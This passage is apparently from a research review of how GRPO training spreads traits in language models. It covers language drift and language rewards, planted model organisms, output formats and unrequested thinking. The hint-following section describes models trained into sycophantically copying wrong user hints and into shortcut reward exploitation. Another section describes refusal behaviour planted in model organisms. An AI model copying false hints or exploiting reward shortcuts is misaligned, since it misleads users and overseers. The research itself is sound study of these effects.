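Hard problems do not cause drift if the model is also trained on solutions in the user's language. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on Korean solutions to the same mixture of problems, and it still wrote about 95 per cent of its words in Korean. But it solved only 30.9 per cent of the MATH500 problems, far fewer than the model that drifted into English during GRPO.

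### What it costs to keep the user's language

Park and colleagues tried three remedies on the Ukrainian Llama run. In the first, they added half the proportion of Ukrainian words in each answer to its correctness reward. In the second, they gave a fixed bonus of 0.5 to answers that were at least half Ukrainian and longer than ten words. In the third, they left the reward unchanged but discarded any answer in which at least half the words were English and sampled a replacement, so mostly English answers never entered a group.

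| Training on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| With reward for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| With fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian answers | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| With mostly English answers discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

A rough calculation shows why the first remedy works. Before training, Llama solved 54 per cent of Ukrainian questions and 80 per cent of English ones. If it could also solve 80 per cent of Ukrainian questions by reasoning in English, its average reward would be 0.80 for answering in English and 1.03 for answering in Ukrainian (0.54 for correctness plus 0.49 for language). Training would therefore favour Ukrainian.

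All three remedies kept most of the reasoning in Ukrainian but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Accuracy was 53.8 per cent before training, so they lost between two fifths and half of GRPO's gain. The earlier version of the paper put this loss at up to about 30 per cent of the gain. Discarding English answers is the most informative remedy because it adds no reward, and accuracy still fell by 7 points. An added reward might lower accuracy simply by competing with the correctness reward, as could have happened in DeepSeek's ablation. For this model, then, the loss probably comes from reasoning in Ukrainian.

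Huang and colleagues' German-trained model averaged 61.4 per cent accuracy on MATH500 problems in six languages. When they added a prompt and a reward for using the question's language, its language consistency on German problems reached 99.9 per cent, but its average accuracy fell to 52.0 per cent. They gave language and correctness equal weight, so some of this loss may come from the language reward competing with the reward for correctness.

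Park and colleagues describe the drift as largely irreversible, but their experiment does not test this. They took a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, trained it with GRPO on Korean questions, and saw its Korean word ratio fall steeply. They describe no language reward in this run. If correct answers earn the same reward in English and Korean, nothing in the reward favours a return to Korean, so the result is better read as another case of drift. A test of reversibility would start with the Llama model that had drifted away from Ukrainian and try to train it to use Ukrainian again.

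A language reward alone might fail in that test, because it has no effect on groups in which every answer is in English. The model would first need to produce some Ukrainian again, perhaps after fine-tuning on Ukrainian solutions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples was enough to make a model reason in Greek, although the base model had not followed the instruction to do so on 72 per cent of items.

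### Apple's larger comparison

The drawbacks look smaller in *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study that covers many more models and languages. Dobler and colleagues trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. The 11 training languages ranged from English, Chinese and German to Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. The tasks were puzzles and exercises that a program generated in each language and made harder as the model improved.

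The study compares rewarding reasoning in English with rewarding reasoning in the language of the prompt. A correct answer received a reward of 1, plus 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for reasoning in the rewarded language. A wrong answer received nothing. Because every run included a language reward, the study does not show whether these models would drift into English under a reward for correctness alone.

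Both rewards usually produced the intended language. On questions in the training language, models with the English reward used English in 90.7 per cent of rollouts, and models with the prompt-language reward used the prompt's language in 94.9 per cent. For a few training languages, however, Qwen3-4B-Base and the smallest Gemma model were still reasoning in the prompt's language after 500 steps, even though English earned a bonus and gave better results when the models did adopt it.

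Reasoning can also drift into languages other than English. When Dobler and colleagues trained a model on a single language and rewarded it for using that language, the model tended to keep using it when questions were in other languages. Averaged over such models, 51 per cent of rollouts on questions in unfamiliar languages were in the training language, 35 per cent in the question's own language and 9 per cent in English. The models had learned to use a particular language rather than to match the user's. Models trained on all 11 languages at once did learn to match the user's language, even when it was outside the training set.

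Some of the starting models already answered almost entirely in English when prompted in most other languages. Dobler and colleagues used the prompt-language reward only if at least 2.5 per cent of a model's initial answers were in the prompt's language. The Qwen3 base models met this threshold, but SmolLM3 and most of the Qwen3 models that had been through further training met it only for Chinese. The further training may have made these models less likely to answer in the prompt's language, but the comparison does not show which part of that training was responsible.

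On questions in the training language, accuracy was 1.3 to 4.1 points higher with the English reward than with the prompt-language reward, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. These differences are a cleaner estimate of how much accuracy is lost by avoiding English, because both sets of models had a second reward of the same size. They are not directly comparable with the 7 to 9 points that Llama lost, since the models, languages and tasks differ. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one model and language.

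### Whether English is incidental

Reasoning in English often helps the model find the answer, so it is often not incidental. Llama scored higher when it was free to use English, and in Apple's study English reasoning still scored higher on average even after models had trained in the other language.

Accuracy may not explain all of the drift. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) deliberately included answers in several languages in each GRPO group. For every question, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave one answer in a language of its choice and four in languages the researchers picked at random. The reward depended only on correctness and format. Before training, the model was more accurate on average when told to answer in Chinese than in English.

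Training first moved the model towards Chinese, then back to English. When Wu and colleagues let the model choose its language, it answered 90 per cent of Bengali questions in English before training. After one pass through the data, it answered 68 per cent of them in Chinese, but after three passes it answered over 99 per cent of both Thai and Bengali questions in English. Wu and colleagues suggest that imbalanced pretraining data or the way the model splits text into tokens may be responsible. English reasoning may also have improved faster during training and become more accurate than Chinese. Measuring accuracy in each language after every pass would show whether English spread because it produced more correct answers or for some other reason.

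Even where English earns higher rewards, GRPO compares how well the model reasons in each language now, not how well it could after more practice. If Llama reasons badly in Ukrainian at step 100, its English answers earn higher rewards, and it then practises Ukrainian less and less. An early accuracy gap can therefore permanently decide which language the model reasons in, even if training in Ukrainian would have closed much of the gap. The small average differences in Apple's study suggest that this happens in some cases, particularly for languages the model already knows well.

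Sullivan and Koller offer a more pessimistic argument. They prove that loosening any limit on how far a model may depart from human language allows a higher expected reward, and they suggest that this may explain why language rewards reduce accuracy. However, their measure of this departure covers the final answer as well as the reasoning, and it can grow merely because the model becomes more certain of the right answers. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model must give up Ukrainian to solve more problems.

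The drift can be a problem for the user even when it has a good cause. A pupil who asks for help in Ukrainian may want to learn from each step, which is harder if the explanation is in English, even if the final answer is correct. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* makes this argument for Greek, treating the reasoning as the product and an English trace as a defect. A reward for the final answer gives the model no credit for an explanation the pupil can read. Developers who want one have to train for it and may have to accept a few more wrong answers, especially in languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

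## Traits planted by researchers: following wrong hints and refusing in Chinese

The studies of language mixing and language drift began with a habit that a model already had and tried to find its cause. That is difficult when nobody knows how common the habit was before training or how strongly it correlated with correct answers. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that the datasets used to turn a base model into an assistant contain many accidental patterns, which developers often overlook but models learn. Researchers who plant a trait themselves know what the pattern is, and they can change how the trait relates to the reward while keeping everything else the same, to see whether the outcome changes.

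Biologists have used the same approach. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and a male with a long tail might attract mates because of the tail or because he is healthier. In 1982 Malte Andersson shortened the tails of some males and glued the cut feathers onto the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, so the tail itself made a difference.

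A model organism is a language model in which researchers have deliberately planted a behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend testing it both on prompts that should trigger the behaviour and on matching prompts without the trigger. Otherwise, a model that always shows the behaviour would pass.

### Hints that are sometimes right

Soubki and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to follow hints in its prompts during training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four possible answers. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, for example that the user's guess was B. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the hint.

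Each run had 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight responses per question. The researchers ran every condition with three random seeds. Runs with the same seed used the same questions in the same order, so the conditions differed only in the hints.

Soubki and colleagues tested each of 512 questions with two different wrong hints to measure how much the hints influenced the model's answers. If the correct answer was D and the hints were A and B, for example, they measured how often the model chose A when the hint was A, and subtracted how often it chose A when the hint was B. The result is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. Simply counting how often the answer matched a wrong hint would have exaggerated the hint's influence, because a model that guesses will match it a quarter of the time.

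The researchers call following wrong hints sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. Some hints contained only another person's suggestion, so "hint-following" is more accurate.

| Hint accuracy in training | Average reward for always copying | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
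| No hint | – | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without hints answered 99 per cent of the test questions correctly when given no hints, so 100 updates were enough to learn the arithmetic. The Price equation reproduced the average change in hint-following to within 0.016 in every condition, but for a trait of the output it would fit whatever the cause. The table is better evidence because it compares two sets of runs that differed only in the accuracy of their hints. Five of the nine runs with hints that were right at least half the time ended in near-total copying, and none of the six runs with less accurate hints did.

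### A shortcut more than a passenger

Unlike an incidental trait, copying an accurate hint itself causes higher reward. A model that guesses among four options earns an average reward of 0.25, while a model that copies a hint earns an average reward equal to the hint's accuracy. Copying became established only in conditions where it earned more reward than guessing.

The same reasoning explains when GRPO should favour copying. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the hints and $a$ the accuracy of answers that ignore them. When the hint is right, copying beats ignoring it by $1-a$. When the hint is wrong, copying does worse by $a$. The average accuracy gap is therefore

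$$p(1-a) - (1-p)\,a = p - a,$$

leaving aside the different weights that GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives to different questions. Copying becomes more common as long as the hints are more accurate than the model's own arithmetic. With hints that are right 90 per cent of the time, the model's arithmetic has to become very good before selection turns against copying. With hints that are right 50 per cent of the time, it can overtake them sooner. The outcome depends on which grows faster, which may be why runs with the same hint accuracy ended differently.

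A model that learns to copy hints before it learns to work out the answers can get stuck. If it copies every hint, all eight responses to a question give the same letter and earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero. In the 50 per cent condition, the run that ended in copying could have nearly doubled its reward by working out the answers, but GRPO can reinforce arithmetic only if some responses still use it.

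Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, describe similar behaviour as shortcut reasoning. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems in which each question's index number was its correct answer. The model eventually earned more reward than one trained on the same task without the hidden answers, but it failed when they removed the hint or made it misleading.

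Soubki and colleagues could reply that the behaviour they measured, following wrong hints, was never rewarded. Whenever responses to a question with a wrong hint differed in reward within a group, the copied answers were among the failures and had negative advantages. The habit spread because training also rewarded copying right hints, and a model that can't do the arithmetic can't tell right hints from wrong ones. Following wrong hints is therefore a side effect of a rewarded shortcut, rather than a trait that merely appears alongside good answers.

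The example of the widowbird's tail has the same problem. Andersson's experiment suggests that the tail is a cause of reproductive success, but Soubki and colleagues present it as a trait that accompanies that success without causing it.

### Features inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that are not directly visible in the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. Theirs had 32,768 features and took its input from layer 12 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B-Base. They trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K's word problems for 20 updates, in three runs. They scored each answer on a feature by taking the feature's highest activation at any token.

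The researchers chose these features before training but did not plant them. They picked the five features that correlated most positively with correctness in the untrained model's answers (about 0.26), the five that correlated most negatively (about −0.38) and five controls with correlations near zero. They then trained only the layers after layer 12. A given text therefore produced the same activations in layer 12 throughout training, so a feature's average could change only because the model wrote different texts.

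The positive features generally rose and the negative ones generally fell, mostly within the first three to five updates. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall. For the ten non-control features, the change predicted by the Price equation at each update correlated at 0.98 with the observed change. A correlation measured before training also indicated which way a feature would move, which is the more informative result.

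The meaning of the correlation is less clear. Soubki and colleagues calculated it across answers to many different questions, so it may partly reflect which questions were easy rather than which answers were good. Some features may also have been closely tied to what caused success. The prompt gave the model four worked examples before each problem, and the checker read the last number labelled as an answer, so a base model that solved the problem and then invented another one would usually get no reward. Learning to stop after the first solution would both raise accuracy quickly and reduce the activity of any feature that responds to the start of a new question. This is only a guess, because the researchers did not identify what the features respond to.

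In a second version, the researchers trained all the layers, so layer 12's response to a given text could also change. The average size of this transmission effect was 55 per cent of the average observed change for the positive features and 2 per cent for the negative ones. One of the positive features fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates in every run. Selection alone would have raised it by about 0.10, because the model wrote more answers that activated it, but the feature's response to the same text weakened by about 0.15. Someone who tracked only the average would have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

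### One language to answer, the other to refuse

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, planted a habit involving the language of reasoning. They used Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it model and school science questions from the ARC-Easy collection. A tag before each question assigned it to set A or set B.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples, divided equally among four combinations of language and set. The model itself had written the reasoning in English and translated it into Chinese. To make a refusal, they kept the reasoning and replaced the final answer with a 0. The table gives the intended behaviour in each cell and how often the fine-tuned model showed it on new questions, averaged over three seeds.

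| Reasoning language | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| English | correct answer, 90% | refusal, 98% |
| Chinese | refusal, 98% | correct answer, 88% |

Barzdukas and colleagues call each row a conditional policy, meaning a rule for how the model behaves on each kind of prompt. When nothing fixed the language, the model reasoned in Chinese on about 40 per cent of questions in both sets.

Next they trained it with GRPO for 200 updates on set B alone, with four answers per group and a KL penalty weight of 0.04. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on the language.

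| Stage | Set A correct | Set A in Chinese | Set B correct | Set B in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 55% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| After GRPO on set B | 11% | 95% | 87% | 97% |

The model now reasoned in Chinese almost everywhere, including on set A, where its accuracy collapsed.

The change in language accounts for nearly all the change in accuracy. If the model reasons in Chinese on 42 per cent of set B and gets 88 per cent of those questions right, it should score about 37 per cent overall, and it scored 38. With 97 per cent in Chinese, it should score 85, and it scored 87. On set A, the same calculation gives 54 per cent before GRPO and about 5 per cent after it; the measured scores were 55 and 11. GRPO therefore mainly changed how often the model used each language, and hardly needed to make it better at science.

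The reward very strongly favoured Chinese reasoning on set B, where answers with Chinese reasoning were correct 88 per cent of the time and those with English reasoning at most 2 per cent. That gap of at least 86 percentage points compares with 25 points between mixed-language and other answers in the eight-rollout algebra example.

Chinese reasoning was not incidental either, at least in this model, because the language came first and determined whether the model would answer. The refusals on set A are a better example of an incidental behaviour. GRPO never trained on set A questions, so refusing them did not affect the reward. The refusals spread because fine-tuning had tied them to Chinese reasoning, which earned reward on set B.

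All the reported language runs used set B for training. Training on set A should push the model towards English. If it does, that would rule out a general tendency to move towards Chinese under GRPO.

### Controls with names, wrong answers and years

Barzdukas and colleagues ran that reversed test in a simpler experiment that marked the two policies with names instead of languages. Under one policy, the model began with "I am Alice", answered the questions in set A and refused those in set B. Under the other, it began with "I am Bob" and did the opposite. The two sets contained the same questions and differed only in their tag. The model almost always answered as Alice after GRPO on set A, and as Bob after GRPO on set B. In each case, accuracy on the other set fell to zero. The name that took over therefore depended on which answers earned reward, not on a bias towards one name.

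The table shows this result for two sizes of model, together with two variations.

| Version | Model | Accuracy on the trained set | Accuracy on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Names | Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Names, with a wrong letter instead of a refusal | Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Names, with two kinds of task instead of tags | Gemma 3 4B | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |

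Before any of this training, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 65 per cent on the same questions, so GRPO roughly restored an ability the model already had. In the third row, the unhelpful policy gave the letter after the correct one, so the effect does not depend on refusal as an easy way to fail. In the last row, the researchers removed the tags and used science questions as one set and reading comprehension as the other. The collapse therefore does not require artificial tags, although the model can still easily tell the two tasks apart.

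Another experiment tested two policies that earn the same reward. Questions were tagged with years from 2024 to 2027, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. In the fine-tuning data, 80 per cent of examples followed a policy that stopped at 2024, 15 per cent one that stopped at 2025, and 5 per cent one that stopped at 2026. Barzdukas and colleagues then applied GRPO to questions tagged 2025, which the last two policies answer equally well. Afterwards, the model followed the 2025 policy 81 per cent of the time. The ratio of the 2025 policy to the 2026 policy rose from three to one in the fine-tuning data to more than four to one.

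Refusing questions labelled 2026 did not affect the reward for questions labelled 2025, so of the planted traits it best fits the definition of incidental. The policy that included it beat an equally rewarded alternative because it was more common at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that such a lead must grow in an idealised mixture of fixed policies, much as Geodesic did for single actions. Further training on questions labelled 2026 moved the model to the 2026 policy, which it then followed 96 per cent of the time. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because every planted policy refused them.

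### How planting affects the result

Planting a trait can also change a model's other behaviour. Wang and colleagues retested 80 models that another team had fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models' scores for general conversation averaged 86 per cent of the original model's, and their reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems had become easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by training on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage.

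Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed each quirk about equally often. Tools for reading a model's internal activations still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Both studies are about such tools, not GRPO, but their results are a reason to repeat an experiment with traits planted in different ways.

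In the language experiment, the strength of the planted link matters most. Fine-tuning made English reasoning on set B end in refusal 98 per cent of the time, and Barzdukas and colleagues had to revise how they produced the reasoning texts before they got a stable mixture of the two policies. In ordinary training, one language might be only a few points more accurate than another, and the gap could vary from question to question. Much as Soubki and colleagues varied the accuracy of the hints, Barzdukas and colleagues could test weaker links, for example by planting English reasoning that is right half the time and Chinese reasoning that is right 55 per cent of the time. If Chinese still took over after a few thousand updates, a small accuracy gap would be a more plausible explanation for the habits of models such as R1-Zero.

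## Output formats and unrequested step-by-step thinking

Barzdukas and colleagues planted a habit in a finished model whose pretraining data they had not chosen. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, so they knew which formats of mathematical solution were in the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, most of these models wrote almost entirely in one format. Something similar happens in models that can answer with or without thinking first. When researchers trained such models in non-thinking mode, the models began to reason at length anyway.

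### Three ways of writing a solution

Zhao and colleagues built models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data combined mathematical documents with varying amounts of three collections of solved problems:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems. Each solution is a Python function, always with the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million. The solutions contain Python code between special tags.
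- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million. The solutions are in ordinary prose and formulas, without code.

A program recognised the two code formats by the function name or the tags, and counted everything else as prose.

The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K's primary-school problems, with eight answers per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used PPO for most runs and repeated several with GRPO. In a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections, the TinyGSM format displaced the others within the first pass through the training questions, which was also when accuracy rose fastest.

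GRPO runs generally ended with a single format too, but less smoothly. In one run, the model first moved towards prose, then switched to TinyGSM, and its accuracy collapsed temporarily during the switch. A third method, expert iteration, changed the mix of formats only slightly. It fine-tunes the original model on correct answers, uses the fine-tuned model to generate new ones, then starts again from the original model. Zhao and colleagues think these restarts explain the smaller shift.

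With PPO, raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose answers at about the same accuracy. With GRPO, the TinyGSM format still became dominant at the higher weight.

### When the winning format was not the most accurate

The winner depended on the pretraining mixture and the size of the model. In the table, "4×" means the researchers repeated a collection four times in the pretraining data. All these runs used PPO.

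| Parameters | Solved problems in pretraining | Winning format | Position before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | 28% of answers, against 62% for OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8× OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | less accurate than TinyGSM |
| 1 billion | all three collections | prose | rarest format, and less accurate than TinyGSM |
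| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | prose | less accurate than TinyGSM |

In most runs, the format that came to dominate was the one with the highest accuracy after pretraining. The run with 8× OpenMathInstruct1 was an exception. Its model ended up less accurate than the 4× model and got worse towards the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning.

When the larger models moved to prose, they also moved to the format that was less accurate at first, but they finished with higher accuracy than the small models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems in prose. If its prose solutions improved faster than its code during training, they could have overtaken it.

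The researchers could make these comparisons only because they controlled the pretraining data. Many studies of reinforcement learning use Alibaba's Qwen models, but Alibaba has not published the mathematical and programming data behind them. If a Qwen model starts writing more code during reinforcement learning, outsiders can't tell how common code solutions were in its earlier training data or how it would have behaved without them. Some Qwen models write more code even when the rewards are random, so a format's dominance after training is not by itself evidence that the reward favoured it.

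Zhao and colleagues could change one dataset in the pretraining mixture and repeat the training. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 changed which format became dominant, although the two models started with similar shares of each format, so the initial shares did not decide the outcome by themselves. Several runs of each mixture would show how much of the difference was due to chance. The same method could test DeepSeek's explanation for language mixing by pretraining models on different proportions of English and Chinese, but Zhao and colleagues leave multilingual mixtures as an open question.

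### Formats that help and quotation marks that don't

Writing code gives a small model an advantage. Zhao and colleagues graded answers in either code format by running the code, so Python did the arithmetic. A model that answers in prose has to do the arithmetic itself. So when TinyGSM displaced prose in the small models, its format probably helped them get correct answers.

This doesn't explain why OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant format in the 8× run, because Python does the arithmetic in that format too. Question difficulty may have distorted the accuracy figures, as it may have done in *Logic-RL*, because Zhao and colleagues calculated each format's accuracy only from the answers that used it. On the same questions, OpenMathInstruct1 may have been at least as accurate as TinyGSM.

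A fairer comparison would make the model use each format on every question. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) did something similar for reasoning styles in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. They began an answer in a particular style, let the model finish it, and checked the result. Their PPO-trained models had moved towards the styles that succeeded most often. For Zhao and colleagues' models, starting each answer with TinyGSM's function name or OpenMathInstruct1's opening tag would be enough.

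The best example of an incidental trait in these experiments is a much smaller habit, the choice between single and double quotation marks. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, so it had only one format to choose from. Each TinyGSM function begins with a copy of the question in one kind of quotation mark or the other. Python ignores this text, so the choice doesn't affect what the program calculates. The model used both kinds before reinforcement learning and settled on one during it. This may be the rich-get-richer effect that Geodesic found in its toy policy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives a similar proof of that effect.

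A model can keep more than one way of working after GRPO. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two strategies for arithmetic puzzles: working forwards from the starting number and working backwards from the result. At first the model chose between them at random. After GRPO, it worked forwards when it had to find the result and backwards when it had to find the starting number, and it solved at least 95 per cent of each kind of puzzle. Models with only one strategy levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent overall.

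When the researchers chose training puzzles so that 90 per cent suited working forwards, about 90 per cent of the answers worked forwards. A format can therefore become more common because the training questions favour it, even if the model still uses another format where that works better. Reinforcement learning can also produce new strategies, as it did in the controlled experiments of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by combining short sequences of steps that the base model already knew.

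### Why longer reasoning can spread

The length of an answer can affect its accuracy even more directly than its format does. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small models to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the final answer. After pretraining, the models produced long and short answers in about those proportions. The long answers were nearly always right, while the short ones were guesses that were right half the time.

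Because the accuracy gap was so large, reinforcement learning quickly favoured the long answers, even though the reward depended only on the final number. The models' usual answer grew from one number to 50 numbers, and accuracy reached 100 per cent. Length clearly contributed to success here, because the models could not do the calculation in one step.

### Thinking in a mode meant for direct answers

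Hybrid reasoning models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 series, let the user choose between two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty thinking block into the prompt, as if the thinking were already finished, so that the model answers directly. However, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that hybrid models only partly suppress their reasoning in non-thinking mode.

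In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO entirely in non-thinking mode. Each step used 256 mathematics questions with five answers each. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.001.

To measure how far a model had moved towards thinking, they compared its internal activations with those of the original model. They took a fixed set of texts, the original model's own non-thinking answers to 90 AIME problems, and averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens. Let $v$ be the change in this average when the original model reads the same texts with the thinking prompt instead of the non-thinking one. Let $\delta$ be the change that training produces with the non-thinking prompt. The thinking activation shift is

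$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

The value of $\alpha$ is 0 if training has not moved the activations in the direction of thinking, and 1 if it has moved them in that direction by the full difference between the modes. Because the texts stay the same, any change in $\alpha$ is transmission rather than selection in the Price equation's sense.

| Measured in non-thinking mode | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
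|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per answer | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Thinking activation shift | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |

Reflection words include "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent, still well below the 74 per cent the original model achieved in thinking mode. Training moved the model's activations about as far in other directions as towards thinking, so $\alpha$ measures only part of the change.

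### Whether the thinking raised accuracy

Zhu and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between the original and the trained 8-billion-parameter models. They identified the eight directions at each layer that best separated the two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's activations for the same text. Accuracy fell from 41.1 to 24.4 per cent. The original model scored 18.9 per cent, so the intervention removed 75 per cent of the gain from training. Answers shortened from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. Replacing activations along the eight directions with the most variation instead removed only 22 per cent of the gain. With 180 answers per condition, the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two interventions is large.

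When the researchers tripled the weight changes that GRPO had made, the model also showed thinking behaviour in non-thinking mode. Accuracy reached 72 per cent, and about half the answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had not opened one. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 non-thinking answers.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with a different intervention. In trained versions of two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B, they measured how far training had shifted the activations towards thinking, then subtracted that shift. This removed 42 to 79 per cent of the accuracy gain in the nine versions that had both improved and shifted towards thinking, and about half of the gain for GRPO. Two other versions had shifted away from thinking and become less accurate. Reversing their shift raised accuracy,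 so it is unlikely that the intervention simply damages the model.

Thinking was therefore a cause of correct answers, although individual reflection words may still be incidental. Zhu and colleagues pushed the original model's activations towards thinking until it wrote about as many reflection words as the trained model. Its accuracy was 29 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the trained model, so writing "wait" more often evidently does not account for the whole improvement.

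Users may still dislike the result, because they choose non-thinking mode to get an answer quickly. After training, Qwen3-8B's answers were 2.7 times as long. Fine-tuning on example solutions has the same side effect. Liu and Honavar found that, at the same accuracy, it moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards thinking as GRPO did.

### Testing a single GRPO step

To find out why a reward for correctness led to more thinking, Zhu and colleagues examined the advantages. For each of 256 training questions, they sampled 20 answers from the original Qwen3-8B and divided them into groups of five. Because GRPO normalises the rewards, using +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 does not change the advantages.

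Each answer's score measures how much more probable its text was under the original model after the thinking prompt than after the non-thinking one. The last column shows how much more often correct answers than wrong ones outscored a randomly chosen answer.

| Correct out of 5 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Lead of correct answers in resembling thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 5.9 points |
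| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 2.1 points |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 2.5 points |

Within individual groups, correct answers ranked an average of 3 percentile points higher than wrong ones. DeepSeek did not publish this comparison for language mixing, nor did Park and colleagues for language drift. The gap is small, but it favours thinking, as the selection account requires.

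Next, the researchers calculated the GRPO gradient from the 2,990 answers in groups with both right and wrong answers. They updated a fresh copy of the model once and measured the change in $\alpha$. They then repeated this, weighting the same answers differently.

| Weights on the answers | Change in $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| All advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
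| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| +1 for every answer | +0.0006 |

It may seem odd that rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones both push the model towards thinking. But the probabilities of all answers to a question add up to 1, so making correct answers more likely takes probability from wrong ones, and making wrong answers less likely gives probability to correct ones. As in Bay and Yearick's formula, let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average gradients for correct and wrong answers. If the model solves the question with probability $p$, the argument that justifies subtracting a baseline gives, on average over samples,

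$$p\,\bar{s}_+ + (1-p)\,\bar{s}_- = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\bar{s}_- = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar{s}_+.$$

For any one question, then, moving away from the wrong answers is the same direction as moving towards the correct ones. The agreement between the two results is therefore largely expected and adds little independent evidence. They differ because the ratio $p/(1-p)$ varies between questions and samples are finite.

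The values for positive and negative advantages do not add up to the value for both, because the optimiser, Adam, changes every parameter by the same amount, up or down, in its first step. All five updates are equally large and differ only in direction, so the values +0.0072 and +0.0075 do not mean that positive advantages produce 96 per cent of the effect.

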